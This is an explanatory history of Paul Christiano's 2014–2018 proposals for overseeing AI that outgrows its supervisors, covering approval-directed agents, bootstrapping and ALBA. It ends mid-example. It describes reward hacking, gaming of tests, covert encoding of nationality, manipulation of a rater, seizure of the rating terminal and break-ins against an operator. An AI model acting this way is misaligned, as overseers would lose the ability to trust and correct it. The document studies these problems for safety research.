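# From approval-directed agents to iterated distillation and amplification, 2014–2018

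## The problem of supervising an AI that outgrows its supervisor

Between 2014 and 2018 the American computer scientist Paul Christiano, at first alone and later with colleagues at the AI company OpenAI, developed a series of proposals for training AI systems that are more capable than the people supervising them: approval-directed agents, ALBA, capability amplification, iterated distillation and amplification, and debate. They all start from the problem that people cannot reliably judge work that is too complicated for them to follow. This is an obstacle because training can improve a system only if there is some way to tell its better attempts from its worse ones, and for most useful tasks that has meant asking a person.

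In this report, the *overseer* is the person or system whose judgments supply the training signal for an AI. The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between an AI and its overseer. An AI is *aligned* if it is trying to serve its user's interests as well as its abilities allow. Christiano similarly told the podcast host Daniel Filan in December 2021 that an aligned system is trying to do what you want it to do. An assistant can be aligned in this sense and still book the wrong train by mistake. It is not aligned if it is working toward someone else's ends, however capable it is.

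### Where a training signal comes from

A training signal evaluates how well a system is doing, in a form that a learning algorithm can use to improve it. Textbooks tend to treat the signal as given. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) points out that in practice the signal has to come from somewhere, and that a wrong one can produce unintended and sometimes dangerous behaviour.

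Supervising an AI is easy when a short program can evaluate its work, such as by counting the score in a game of Go or checking whether a list of numbers is in order. Most real tasks have no such program. Suppose a city wants an AI to design its public transport. The developers have roughly three options.

Developers can have the system imitate a person. A human planner produces designs, and the system learns to produce similar ones. Developers train image classifiers this way, on pictures that people have labelled, and they can train a robot on recordings of a person steering it remotely. Imitation appeals mostly because it keeps a system close to things people already do, but this also limits the system, since one that copies a planner well will design about as well as the planner.

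They can instead ask a person to judge the system's work. The system proposes a design, the planner scores it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of design more likely. Learning from scores is called *reinforcement learning*, while learning from examples of correct answers is called *supervised learning*. Judging is often easier than doing. Most diners, for example, can tell a good meal from a bad one without being able to cook either. A judge can therefore sometimes train a system to do better than the judge could, but the judge still has to be able to recognise good work.

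The developers can instead reward something measurable that tends to go along with good transport, such as short waiting times. This stand-in is called a *proxy*. It is quick and easy to use, and it isn't limited by any planner's ability.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by who or what can supply the signal, and give an example of each kind:

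| | A program can supply the signal | A person can supply the signal | Neither can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

Most machine learning in 2018 dealt with tasks such as image classification and game playing. Researchers were just beginning to explore reinforcement learning from human judgments for tasks like "driving well." The three wrote that there seemed to be no general method for the tasks in the last column.

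### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Without a method, developers who face a task in the last column usually use a proxy, which can improve even as the thing it stands for gets worse. Suppose a city has 100 bus stops. The average wait is 5 minutes at 80 busy stops and 30 minutes at 20 quiet ones on the outskirts, so the average over all stops is 10 minutes. A human planner told to reduce that figure might add a few buses and get it to 9, which also improves the service. A system given the same instruction, but able to search through millions of possible networks, will sooner or later find the one that closes the 20 quiet stops. This reduces the average to 5 minutes without adding a bus, but it removes a fifth of the city's stops.

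Waiting time was a reasonable rough indicator, because shorter waits and better service go together among the networks that planners ordinarily draw up. But the score of any design is its real worth plus some error, so a search for the highest score also selects for large errors. These errors are small among the familiar designs that a weak search considers, but can be enormous among the strange designs that a strong search reaches. This is the usual explanation for Goodhart's law, which Christiano and his co-authors quote in its common form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Their example is user satisfaction. Users' reports are a decent guide to whether a product benefits society in the long run, but an agent that maximises those reports may do so by keeping up fraudulent appearances or by manipulating users into giving high ratings.

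Christiano had worked on this problem two years earlier, when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a survey of practical safety research. The paper describes an office-cleaning robot whose designers reward it for an environment free of messes. The robot might switch off its own vision so that it finds no messes, or cover them with something it cannot see through. The paper calls this *reward hacking*, an easy solution that formally maximises the reward but defeats its purpose. It requires no malice, because training favours any behaviour that scores well, including switching off the camera.

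### Two designs for one city

If the developers replace the proxy with a human judge, the judge may struggle to evaluate the AI's work. Suppose the AI gives the city two complete transit designs. One centres on a new underground line fed by buses, and the other has forty kilometres of tramway and a redrawn bus network. Each runs to a thousand pages of timetables, passenger forecasts, construction schedules and financing over thirty years. The city's chief planner has to say which is better, because that answer is the training signal.

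The planner could not have demonstrated the task, since no single person could have produced either design. Judging the designs is hardly easier. The planner can check that the hospital has a station and that the totals in the summary add up, but which design is better may depend on how a delay on one line spreads to the others at rush hour, where people will choose to live once the lines open, or an assumption in the ninth appendix. Christiano and his co-authors grant that a person may be able to judge such work in the very long run, after a design has been built, but object that learning from such feedback is very slow. Training that needs thousands of judgments is impractical if each one takes decades.

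So the planner will judge by what is visible, such as a clear summary and a layout that resembles networks known to work. The planner's verdict is therefore also a proxy for which design is better. It is fairly reliable when the designs come from ordinary colleagues, but less so when they come from a system strongly optimized to win the planner's preference. The wider the capability gap, the more room there is for a design to look better to the planner than it is.

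This problem is harder than the one that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called *scalable oversight* in 2016. In that paper's example, a cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones. The people in the office can say whether they have lost anything, but nobody wants to ask them every few minutes. With the two transit designs, even paying the planner for another week may not produce a right answer.

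Cities build transit systems even though no single person understands the whole of one. A planning department divides the work so that one engineer handles signalling, another handles the budget, and someone else fits the pieces together. The claim in the 2018 paper is only that a *single* human can neither perform such tasks nor understand enough of the situation to judge them. This leaves open what an organised group could do, and most of Christiano's later proposals try to make use of what such a group can do.

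Another way to avoid relying on a judge is to have the AI infer what people want from their behavior, which researchers call *inverse reinforcement learning*. Christiano and his co-authors argue that, for tasks beyond human scale, this would require a model of human thinking good enough to predict what people would prefer if they were less limited. Observation alone cannot settle which such model is right, because nobody can observe the true preferences and compare them with the model's predictions.

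In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), a guest post on Christiano's blog summarising his scheme, Ajeya Cotra placed all these methods on a spectrum. At one end are methods that stick closely to human behaviour or to human judgment of each small choice. They considerably reduce the risk of misalignment, but do not eliminate it, and they severely limit what the system can do. At the other end are methods that reward eventual results and let the system find its own way to achieve them. These can produce abilities no human has, but the objective is probably not quite the right one, and Cotra warns that even an "almost" right objective could have a disastrous optimum. Christiano wanted to combine the abilities of the second kind of method with the safety of the first. In successive versions of his scheme, he proposed strengthening the overseer along with the AI, by having already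 trained systems help people supervise the next one.

### Christiano and the works of 2014–2018

Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley, when the 2016 survey appeared. He finished a doctorate in learning theory (the mathematics of what algorithms can learn from data) in 2017, then went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team. He had moved to the Alignment Research Center by the time Filan interviewed him. He told Filan that he pictured a future in which machines do virtually all the important mental work, and he compared failed alignment to having ten bad employees for every living person. By default, he expected this to end in a gradual drift, with humans understanding less and less of what is going on.

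Most of the works below are blog posts, some of them only a page long.

- 1 December 2014: *Approval directed agents*, an essay by Christiano that the website Arbital also carried, describes an agent that takes the action it expects its overseer to rate highest after long consideration.
- 21 December 2014: Christiano follows it with a short post on *bootstrapping*, using each trained system to help oversee a slightly stronger successor.
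- 29 January 2016: Christiano defines HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an imagined unlimited tree of humans who answer questions by asking further copies of the same tree.
- Early 2016: Christiano proposes ALBA, short for "algorithm learning by bootstrapped approval-maximization", a training scheme that repeatedly builds a slow, strong system out of a weak one and trains a fast system to match it.
- June 2016: Amodei, Olah, Christiano and three others publish their survey of safety problems.
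- 2 October 2016: Christiano sets out *capability amplification*, the making of a better system from many uses of a weaker one, as a research problem of its own.
- 19 October 2017: Christiano compares his approach with DeepMind's Go-playing program in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*.
- 24 February 2018: Christiano, in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that AI will probably transform the world through a continuous acceleration and not through one sudden breakthrough.
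- March 2018: Cotra's summary gives the alternating scheme the name *iterated distillation and amplification*, or IDA.
- May 2018: Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei propose *debate*, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.
- October 2018: Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei publish the amplification paper, with the first experiments, all on small algorithmic tasks.

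The debate paper came out five months before the amplification paper, although amplification is the older idea by at least a year and a half.

### Two meanings of "gradual"

Nearly every one of these proposals depends on something happening gradually, and the word covers two different things.

The first is *step size*, or how much stronger a newly trained system is than the one before it. If the new system is only a little stronger, people working with its predecessor have some hope of checking it. A developer may be able to choose the step size, for instance by stopping a training run early. But developers cannot always tell beforehand how capable the new system will be, and a company with a close rival may not feel free to go slowly.

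The second is *takeoff speed*: how fast AI moves from modest to overwhelming effects on the world. In a *slow takeoff*, AI that is merely very useful changes the economy before anything more powerful exists. Christiano later tied the term to a measurable pattern of economic growth. In a *fast takeoff*, a small group makes a breakthrough and the intermediate stages hardly happen. No single developer controls takeoff speed. Even a slow takeoff would not be slow by everyday standards. Speaking to Filan in 2021, Christiano guessed that one to five years would separate AI that doubles human productivity from AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of his views, would see a good chance of it taking one month.

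A takeoff can be fast in calendar time even if each step is small. Suppose that today's best system scores 1 on some scale of ability, and that a system no human institution could resist scores about 130. One laboratory finds a very cheap way of training and produces a new system every six hours, each 5 per cent stronger than the last. After 100 rounds, which take 25 days, the score reaches roughly 130. At each step the overseers had the help of a system almost as strong as the one they were checking, but for everybody outside the laboratory the takeoff was fast.

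Now suppose the same climb takes the whole industry fifteen years, with dozens of firms selling systems at every level along the way. Governments have time to pass laws and amend them. But one of these firms trains a new system only once every five years, and each is about five times as strong as the last. Even though the takeoff is slow, the firm's staff must check each new system with the help of one about a fifth as strong, unless they can borrow a better one from a competitor.

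Christiano's earliest essay already relies on the word "gradually". He wrote that the overseer's capabilities can be "gradually escalated as needed", a line that survives in the copy on Arbital, and that one system can help produce a more effective successor. He meant that the steps from one overseer to the next should be small, which the laboratory with its 25 days could in principle manage as well as anyone.

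## Approval-directed agents and the first plan for a stronger overseer, 2014–2015

In an essay of 1 December 2014, Christiano imagined a human named Hugh and an AI named Arthur. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this behaviour *approval-directed*, in contrast to *goal-directed* behaviour, in which an agent takes whatever action it expects to bring about the best outcome by some fixed standard. Most thinking about AI safety up to then had concentrated on goal-directed machines and how to give them agreeable goals.

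R(a) is the rating Hugh would give to action a after long thought. Arthur picks the action with the largest expected R(a). A goal-directed agent picks the action with the largest expected U, where U scores the resulting state of the world. If Hugh can foresee what each action leads to, the two agents will act in much the same way.

In a game like chess, Hugh wants good moves, but Arthur supplies moves that Hugh would think good, and these can differ. Suppose Arthur sees that giving up its queen wins the game twenty moves later. If Hugh would still call the sacrifice a blunder after studying the board for hours, Arthur does not play it. Arthur also does not play it if Hugh would admire the sacrifice but Arthur is too weak a player to realise this. An action has to look good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of each decision.

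In the copy of the essay on Arbital, Christiano gives several reasons why Hugh would still want Arthur. Hugh hardly ever has to rate anything, because Arthur only predicts what he would say, so one Hugh can oversee any number of Arthurs. The Hugh in the prediction can spend hours on a choice that Arthur must make in a second, and can have assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. The choices can also be very small. Hugh might rate Arthur's decisions about which line of play to examine next, and the final move would result from those decisions. Although Hugh's judgment limits how good each decision can be, if Arthur makes billions of them a second, each as good as Hugh could make it with long thought, the resulting system can be much smarter than Hugh.

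### The bridge

Arthur's behaviour depends on how Hugh rates actions, and the most obvious method, giving the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, goes wrong. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. Driving across is the best action if the bridge holds, so its expected rating is 0.99, against 0.01 for taking a detour. Arthur would therefore drive across, even in a bus full of children, because the ratings depend only on which action turns out best and not on how much better it is.

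One remedy is for Hugh's ratings to reflect how good or bad the possible outcomes are. For example, he might rate a safe crossing at 1, a collapse at 0, and the detour, which adds a few minutes, at 0.999.

| | Bridge holds (99%) | Bridge collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *1 for the best action, 0 otherwise* | | | |
| Drive across | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Take the detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
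| *Ratings that reflect outcomes* | | | |
| Drive across | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Take the detour | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Arthur now takes the detour, and will as long as Hugh rates it above 0.99. A rating that high means Hugh thinks a collapse is more than a hundred times as bad as the delay.

The other remedy is for Hugh to judge Arthur's decision by what Arthur knew at the time. Arthur then gets a bad rating for driving onto a doubtful bridge even if the bridge holds. Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both remedies, and noted that both are easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering.

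In *Abstract approval-direction*, written about a year later, Christiano imagined an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The overseer only has to work out which box more probably holds the diamond, given the AI's evidence and the time the AI has to think. So the overseer needs to know everything the AI knows, but no more than that. This is much easier than scoring whole futures that may run for billions of years, and Christiano thought it made a massive difference to whether the scheme was feasible. But the overseer has to know more as the AI does, so an overseer who was well enough informed last year may not be this year.

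### Three ways to define approval

To build Arthur, somebody has to write code that refers to Hugh's approval. Christiano did not know how a sophisticated AI would work inside, so he considered three kinds of black box that could do the hard thinking.

The easiest system to work with answers questions in ordinary language and attaches probabilities to its answers. The programmer asks it how Hugh would rate action a on a scale from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The program repeats the question for every action and chooses the action with the highest rating. To get a better overseer, the programmer changes the description of Hugh.

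At the opposite extreme, the box handles only perfectly precise statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x." The programmer then needs a mathematical definition of what Hugh would approve of on reflection. Christiano had written down some candidates but was pretty hesitant about them, partly because they involve an outlandish amount of reflection. A person who thinks for long enough may end up with different priorities, or convinced that the world is a simulation. Christiano trusted "what I would say after a few hours" much more, since it stays close to ordinary life.

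In the hardest case, the box can learn only from labelled examples. Arthur keeps a statistical model of what it will observe and what approval each action will receive. At each step it takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Hugh may enter a rating for any action at any time, including actions Arthur did not take, and Arthur updates its model accordingly. Christiano wrote that he would not want to use this version when the stakes were high.

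Christiano trusted this version least, but it is also the closest to how developers now train AI. In a note added to the essay later, he wrote that the scheme could target systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network in small steps to reduce its errors, and that such training most resembles learning from examples.

### Why approval might be safer than a goal

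An AI with the wrong goal may never correct it, because nothing is wrong by the standard of that goal. The same goes for subtler choices, like how the AI reasons about very small probabilities or infinite quantities. Christiano called this *lock-in*. Approval-direction commits the builders to very little in advance. When something unforeseen comes up, Arthur does what Hugh would approve of then, which can include changing Arthur's own way of reasoning or replacing its overseer. In *Abstract approval-direction* he added that an AI told to shut down will do so if its users reward shutting down, even if it believes it could serve them better by staying on.

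Christiano also expected errors to be mild. If Hugh were apathetic and rated everything after a glance, Arthur would do lacklustre work, and somebody would soon notice unless Hugh had deliberately approved of actions that concealed the problem. Christiano thought that most other mistakes, such as a poorly specified rating process or an agent that reasons badly about Hugh, would probably have similarly mild effects. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has reason to hide the error and resist correction.

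This argument is more convincing for careless ratings than for ratings that are wrong in a particular direction. If Hugh gives high marks to any report with a confident tone, Arthur will produce confident reports, and that problem is much harder to spot than low-effort work.

### Goals inside the agent

Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, and it might run a long calculation to improve its predictions. That is goal-directed behaviour, with accurate prediction as the goal. An agent that looks approval-directed from outside could therefore still have internal goals.

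Christiano's answer was to apply the same rule to Arthur's internal decisions. Arthur would run the calculation because Hugh would rate the decision to run it highly. Christiano thought this might even help, because Hugh will sometimes give a high rating to an action he does not understand, and an agent that maximises his ratings might search for such actions. An agent that needs Hugh's approval for each internal step would not search for them, because Hugh would not approve of the search.

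The regress has to stop somewhere. A processor moves a number from one register to another because that is the next instruction. It can't check whether Hugh would approve before every move, because checking would also require moving numbers between registers. Christiano pointed out that goal-directed programs also rest on simple instructions and rules of thumb, which a programmer chose because they serve the goal. He gave an example from his own work, where he had written a crude rule for choosing between two methods for the next step of an optimisation. He could as easily have labelled some examples "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict what he would say.

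This works for a program whose parts a person has designed. It is less clear what it means for an AI found by searching over millions of candidates, where nobody chooses the internal steps. In 2014 Christiano doubted that such a search could produce approval-directed agents. He expected data on approval to be scarce and the builders to have no control over the agent's internal workings. An agent that maximised reported approval in tests also might not do so elsewhere, just as people don't reliably maximise their number of descendants. But he thought it unlikely that anyone would reach advanced AI that way. By 2016 he no longer concluded that approval-direction was out of reach for such AI, and had made this setting his main priority. Of the three big concerns in the original essay, he thought this one, whether an intelligent agent can do without internal goals, was probably the most important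 to follow up.

### Seizing the rating channel

Readers raised a sharper objection in the comments on the essay. One of them said the version of Arthur that learns from examples looked like AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises its expected reward, except that Arthur cares only about its next reward. Such an agent might learn to take over the terminal where Hugh types his ratings and enter a perfect score.

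Christiano replied that an action can affect a rating in two ways. It determines which action Hugh is rating, and it may change Hugh, or whoever is doing the rating. A reward-maximiser counts both effects, while Arthur counts only the first. In Christiano's example, action X causes Hugh to raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 above X. Suppose that Hugh, left alone, rates X at 0.5 and Y at 0.6. A reward-maximiser does X, because it would collect 0.7 for X after the increase and only 0.6 for Y. Arthur compares the two actions under the same Hugh. Y wins by 0.6 to 0.5 without the increase and by 0.8 to 0.7 with it, so Arthur does Y whether or not it expects the increase. This comparison requires Hugh to rate actions that Arthur did not take.

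The reader then asked about an argument so manipulative that reading it would turn Hugh into someone who approves of having read it. Here the order of the ratings changes as well as their level. Let Hugh rate doing nothing at 0.9 and the manipulation at 0.1, while a manipulated Hugh would give 0.1 and 1. The reward-maximiser compares 0.9 with 1 and manipulates him. Arthur weighs both sets of ratings by its estimate p of the chance that Hugh will end up manipulated:

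- doing nothing: 0.9(1 − p) + 0.1p
- manipulating Hugh: 0.1(1 − p) + 1p

At p = 0.05, leaving Hugh alone scores 0.86 and manipulating him scores about 0.15, so Arthur leaves him alone. When p is above about 0.47, manipulation scores higher. Expecting to manipulate Hugh therefore gives Arthur a reason to do it, and the expectation can become self-fulfilling. Christiano accepted this but said that the relative ratings were not a major part of the protection. He put more weight on keeping each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control, and on asking Hugh how he would rate an action assuming it does not happen.

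Hugh still has to see an action to evaluate it. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano conceded that a system that learns from human ratings may submit actions that distort the reviewer's judgment merely by being looked at. He noted that some safety researchers considered this a deal-breaker.

### A test with language models

Ten years later, a team at Google DeepMind built something close to the learned version of Arthur. Their paper, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), cites Christiano's 2014 essay as setting out a similar conceptual target. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if good scores follow later, so an agent can learn to set up a high score several steps ahead. The team's method trains each action only on the score it receives immediately, which includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be in the future. The foresight therefore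 comes from the overseer, and the agent gains nothing by setting up a later trick.

In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured score rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. Models trained by the new method, with the same scoring, got a lower measured score but wrote better code. In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then made decisions based on the rewritten text. Ordinary training, unlike the new method, taught it to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, so that the same facts read more favourably for one applicant than for another.

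These results support Christiano's point about keeping actions small, but they also show its limits. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their agent has no incentive to influence later ratings, but it still has one to influence the present rating, for example by misleading the rater about where an action will lead. The method also doesn't prevent flattery within a single answer. The protection failed, too, when the approval came from letting a frozen copy of a model continue to the end and scoring the result. The rater has to judge instead whether the plan seems good, without seeing how it turned out. The limit set by the weaker party also remains. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent trained on approval would have great difficulty learning such a move.

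*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect overseer in one of the team's toy environments with a learned one. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original data, the agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of runs under ordinary training. With perfect approval, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent of runs. With the best learned overseer, it also never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of runs. Heath trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have avoided cheating only because it had learned very little.

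### Bootstrapping the overseer

If the weaker party limits every decision, a strong Arthur needs a strong Hugh. The first essay already outlines a plan for this, which is to start with simple agents and simple overseers and scale up both in parallel. Arthur might advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer, help him while he rates, or oversee its own successor. Christiano expected the process to work if the simple overseers approve of handing over to more powerful ones and can recognise a real improvement.

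Three weeks later, on 21 December 2014, he turned the outline into a procedure. It relies on the idea that a weak agent, given enough time for each judgment, can supervise a slightly smarter one. That agent can then supervise one slightly smarter than itself, and so on until technology, rather than the overseer, limits how smart the agents can be.

No one has to build this chain link by link. Christiano defined the rating of an action as whatever Hugh would say if, instead of taking the action, Arthur stopped and asked him about it. While Hugh is working out his answer he may put questions to Arthur. Arthur's replies are actions too, so they answer to Hugh's approval in turn, and in rating them Hugh may again consult Arthur. The definition contains the entire regress before Arthur has done anything. (Christiano later studied an idealised regress of this kind under the name HCH.)

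In practice Arthur learns it from examples:

1. Arthur proposes an action.
2. Most of the time Arthur simply takes it. Now and then, at random, the system puts the proposal to Hugh.
3. Hugh evaluates the proposal, using Arthur as an assistant.
4. Hugh's rating goes into the data from which Arthur learns to predict ratings.
5. Arthur gets better, which makes Hugh and Arthur together a better overseer, and the next ratings are more discerning than the last.

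For example, Arthur might negotiate supply contracts. At first it is no help to Hugh, who reads every draft himself and marks down the ones with bad clauses. Once Arthur has learned to find bad clauses, Hugh leaves that task to Arthur and spends the time on how the clauses interact. When his ratings have taught Arthur about interactions too, he can consider how the contract will affect the firm in five years. Hugh is no cleverer, but his ratings now reflect more than he could have assessed alone. They also reflect Arthur's mistakes. If Arthur never learned to recognize one kind of bad clause, Hugh will miss it too because he has stopped looking, and the procedure in the post has no step at which he would find out.

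In a later post, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano described a version of the idea that, he stressed, one could literally write code for. It uses two learning systems, A and B. System A proposes actions, and 99 per cent of them go ahead. The other 1 per cent go to system B, which can let a proposal pass or challenge it. The human operator sees only the challenged proposals and scores both the proposal and the challenge, so that A learns to make good proposals and B learns to raise objections worth hearing. To decide on the scores, the operator can start as many more agents of the same kind as needed, and B reviews every proposal these helpers make.

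The post lists the conditions for this to succeed. AI systems must be nearly as good at explaining their choices as at making them. The operator, working with AI helpers, must be able to judge those explanations as if she were as smart as the helpers. The systems must not learn to get high scores by subverting the evaluation. Christiano called the first condition a tall order. For example, an AI that has learned to fly a drone usually cannot explain why it adjusted a motor.

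### Act-based agents

Christiano soon grouped approval-directed agents with two other kinds of agent. An *imitation learner* takes the action that the user would tell it to take, and a *narrow value learner* takes the action that the user would prefer it to take. All three work from the user's short-term preferences about what to do next, without trying to work out what the user ultimately wants. He called them *act-based agents*, a name he credited to Yudkowsky.

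The case for approval-directed agents is that they need only a rough understanding of people. An AI does not need to know much about its user to predict that the user would disapprove of being killed or manipulated, and would approve of being asked. Christiano pictured the correct interpretation of a person's wishes at the centre of a huge crater of interpretations that are good enough. An AI that lands anywhere in the crater will ask before doing anything drastic, and its users can steer it toward the centre.

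Yudkowsky objected that a system predicting human approval might generalise wrongly. It could conclude that people approve of whatever maximises a certain quantity, get that quantity wrong, and then kill its users because that scored best. Christiano answered that this would be a comically bad prediction, and that even a mediocre predictor should notice the error or at least be unsure. Ryan Carey, another reader, thought the reply held for the sort of actions people ordinarily take, but not for an AI that searches for the highest-scoring action among all possible ones. Carey's point is hard to answer because it is Goodhart's law applied to a predictor of approval, though how much it matters depends on how hard the AI searches.

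In the act-based post, Christiano also wrote that the user and the AI should be roughly intellectual peers, though the user only needs to be close to the AI's level. It seemed fine to him if a person took a few days, with help from other AIs and trusted colleagues, to evaluate a decision that the AI made in a few seconds. He meant this arrangement to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as it was then.

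### Approval without bootstrapping

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, wants to keep the rule but discard the plan for a stronger overseer (*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, 2026). He does not believe that iterated distillation and amplification, which grew out of the bootstrapping idea, will ever produce very powerful systems.

His starting point is a comparison the researcher Abram Demski made in 2018. An agent told to maximise the output of a utility function will rewrite the function to give a higher output. The fix is for the agent to evaluate its plans with its current function, which gives a poor score to the plan of rewriting it. Approval-direction applies the same fix to manipulation. If the human evaluates the plan "brainwash the human" before it is carried out, he will reject it.

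A human cannot inspect billions of plans as the AI considers them, so the AI needs a learned stand-in, which may drift away from the person it represents. The stand-in is also limited to the person's knowledge, so it cannot assess an idea in some future branch of physics. Demski had raised both problems. Christiano's answer was bootstrapping, while Byrnes looks to human pride. Someone who admires an honest friend will usually not trick that friend into thinking him honest, even when he is sure the trick would work. Imagining how appalled the friend would be by the plan deters him now, even though the trick would impress the friend later. Byrnes attributes this to an innate drive he calls "Approval Reward".

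If Byrnes is right about people, then a general intelligence can run on something like Arthur's rule without turning to manipulation. Christiano could not point to such an example in 2014. The example does not help with the limit on ability. As Byrnes told a commenter, a physicist may take pride in living up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom can evaluate string theory. When the same commenter asked how anyone would correct an imagined overseer that had drifted from what is good, Byrnes answered that the post contained no plan for alignment. He also said he did not know whether the analogy leads to a safe design.

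### What "trial and error" takes for granted

The 2014 essay and the bootstrapping post make different assumptions about how far an agent can get ahead of its overseer. In the essay, the two grow more capable together. If Arthur turns out to be smarter than Hugh expects, Christiano wrote, some of its intelligence will be wasted, which is a serious problem but can be "fixed by trial and error". The approach in the bootstrapping post works only if each agent is *slightly* smarter than its overseer, because the overseer can make up for a small difference in ability by thinking for a long time, but perhaps not for a large one.

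The remark about trial and error assumes that Arthur's surplus intelligence goes unused. But elsewhere in the same essay, Christiano allows that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find and take actions that Hugh rates highly by mistake. A more intelligent agent of this kind would find more such actions. The reassurance therefore holds only if Arthur has no internal goals, a question Christiano had left open.

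It also assumes that someone notices the error. A dithering agent is easy to notice, but the essay describes a harder case, in which Hugh accidentally specifies the wrong overseer. That overseer has every reason to approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would find the bug and fix it. Christiano thought this improbable because a botched description of Hugh is unlikely to describe some other intelligent being. He was less sure that this held for the version that learns from examples.

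An error can be corrected only if someone is still able to correct it, a problem Christiano took up in *Concrete approval-directed agents*. Running the evaluation shows the operator which attacks are possible, so that she can block them, but only if the attacks are not catastrophic. B can rebut A's attempts to deceive her, but she may not get a second trial if A threatens her, or breaks into her computer and registers her approval before B has spoken. Christiano's main defence was that users would already have dealt with many "very-slightly-less-powerful" systems before using this one. He had earlier relied on a slightly weaker AI watchdog to filter what A and B told the operator, but gave that up because A and B might find ways to communicate with it.

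The main defence assumes that each new agent is only slightly stronger than the last. If the increase is 5 per cent, the first agent able to attempt a break-in will probably bungle it, and the operator can repair the hole before the next agent arrives. If each agent is five times as strong as the last, the first attempt anyone sees may succeed. Even with small steps, this defence works only if agents attempt break-ins as soon as they are barely able to, because an agent that waited until it was sure of success would leave no failures to learn from.

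Yudkowsky and Christiano were still arguing over this in 2022. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky granted that alignment might be possible with a hundred years of work, but expected people to face the first critical try with fragile, early methods. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but said people can learn something from experiments and failures before it. This was a narrower claim than his 2014 one because he no longer said that the error itself would be fixable.

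The essay favors going gradually because small changes are more predictable and each can draw on help from earlier assistants. But neither the essay nor the bootstrapping post gives a way to keep each step small. Arthur becomes as capable as its training makes it, and Hugh has to keep up. Christiano did not add a throttle, a cap on the ability of the system in training, until ALBA in 2016.

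## ALBA: repeated amplification and distillation, 2016

In February 2016 Christiano turned the 2014 bootstrapping plan into an explicit algorithm, ALBA. The earlier plan had a single agent, Arthur, which improved while helping Hugh rate it. In ALBA the developers train a series of separate systems. Each one gets its rewards from a slower and stronger system built from its predecessor, and a throttle limits how capable each system can become.

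Christiano also wrote a program, *alba*, to pin down exactly how the system would work. It runs the loop, with placeholders for the powerful learning algorithms it would need. In the notes to the code, he called the system theoretical, admitted to "a number of deal-breaking problems", and said that anyone who ran it with powerful AI would definitely not get an aligned system. One version replaces the learning algorithm with a table that memorises the overseer's answers and asks the overseer about any new input. He said that this version runs, but that users would struggle to get anything out of it.

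### The loop

ALBA alternates between fast systems, A1 to AN, and slow ones, starting with B0, a human. The fast systems are learned and answer immediately. Each later slow system, Bk, is a long computation that calls Ak many times.

1. B0 trains A1 by scoring some of its outputs.
2. The developers build B1 by putting A1 in charge of a long computation.
3. B1 trains A2 by scoring some of its outputs.
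4. The developers build B2 out of A2, and continue in this way until some AN is as capable as the learning algorithm can make it.

In the terms Christiano used later, building a B is amplification and training an A is distillation.

The A's train on single-step tasks. Each A receives an input, produces an output, and may get a score for that output alone. Most outputs get no score, because each score requires a slow and expensive B. In 2017 Christiano worked through an example in which a B costs 1,000 times as much to run as an A, and the developers call it once for every 10,000 calls to the A. Scoring then adds 0.01% × 1,000, or 10 per cent, to the cost of training. He allowed another 10 per cent for extra training to keep the learner well behaved on unfamiliar inputs, and said he would be happy with a total overhead of 20 per cent.

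A single call to an A is too short for much thought, so the developers give the A an external memory where a B can keep its intermediate results. At each step, the A sees a small part of that memory and decides what to do next. In Christiano's code, the agent can look at a message, ask a fresh copy of itself a question, or reply. The copy has no memory of earlier conversations, so the message must contain everything it needs.

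### Two rounds with a drug dossier

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a new medicine is safe for patients with weak kidneys. The evidence is 80 pages of trial results, and B0 is a pharmacist named Ines.

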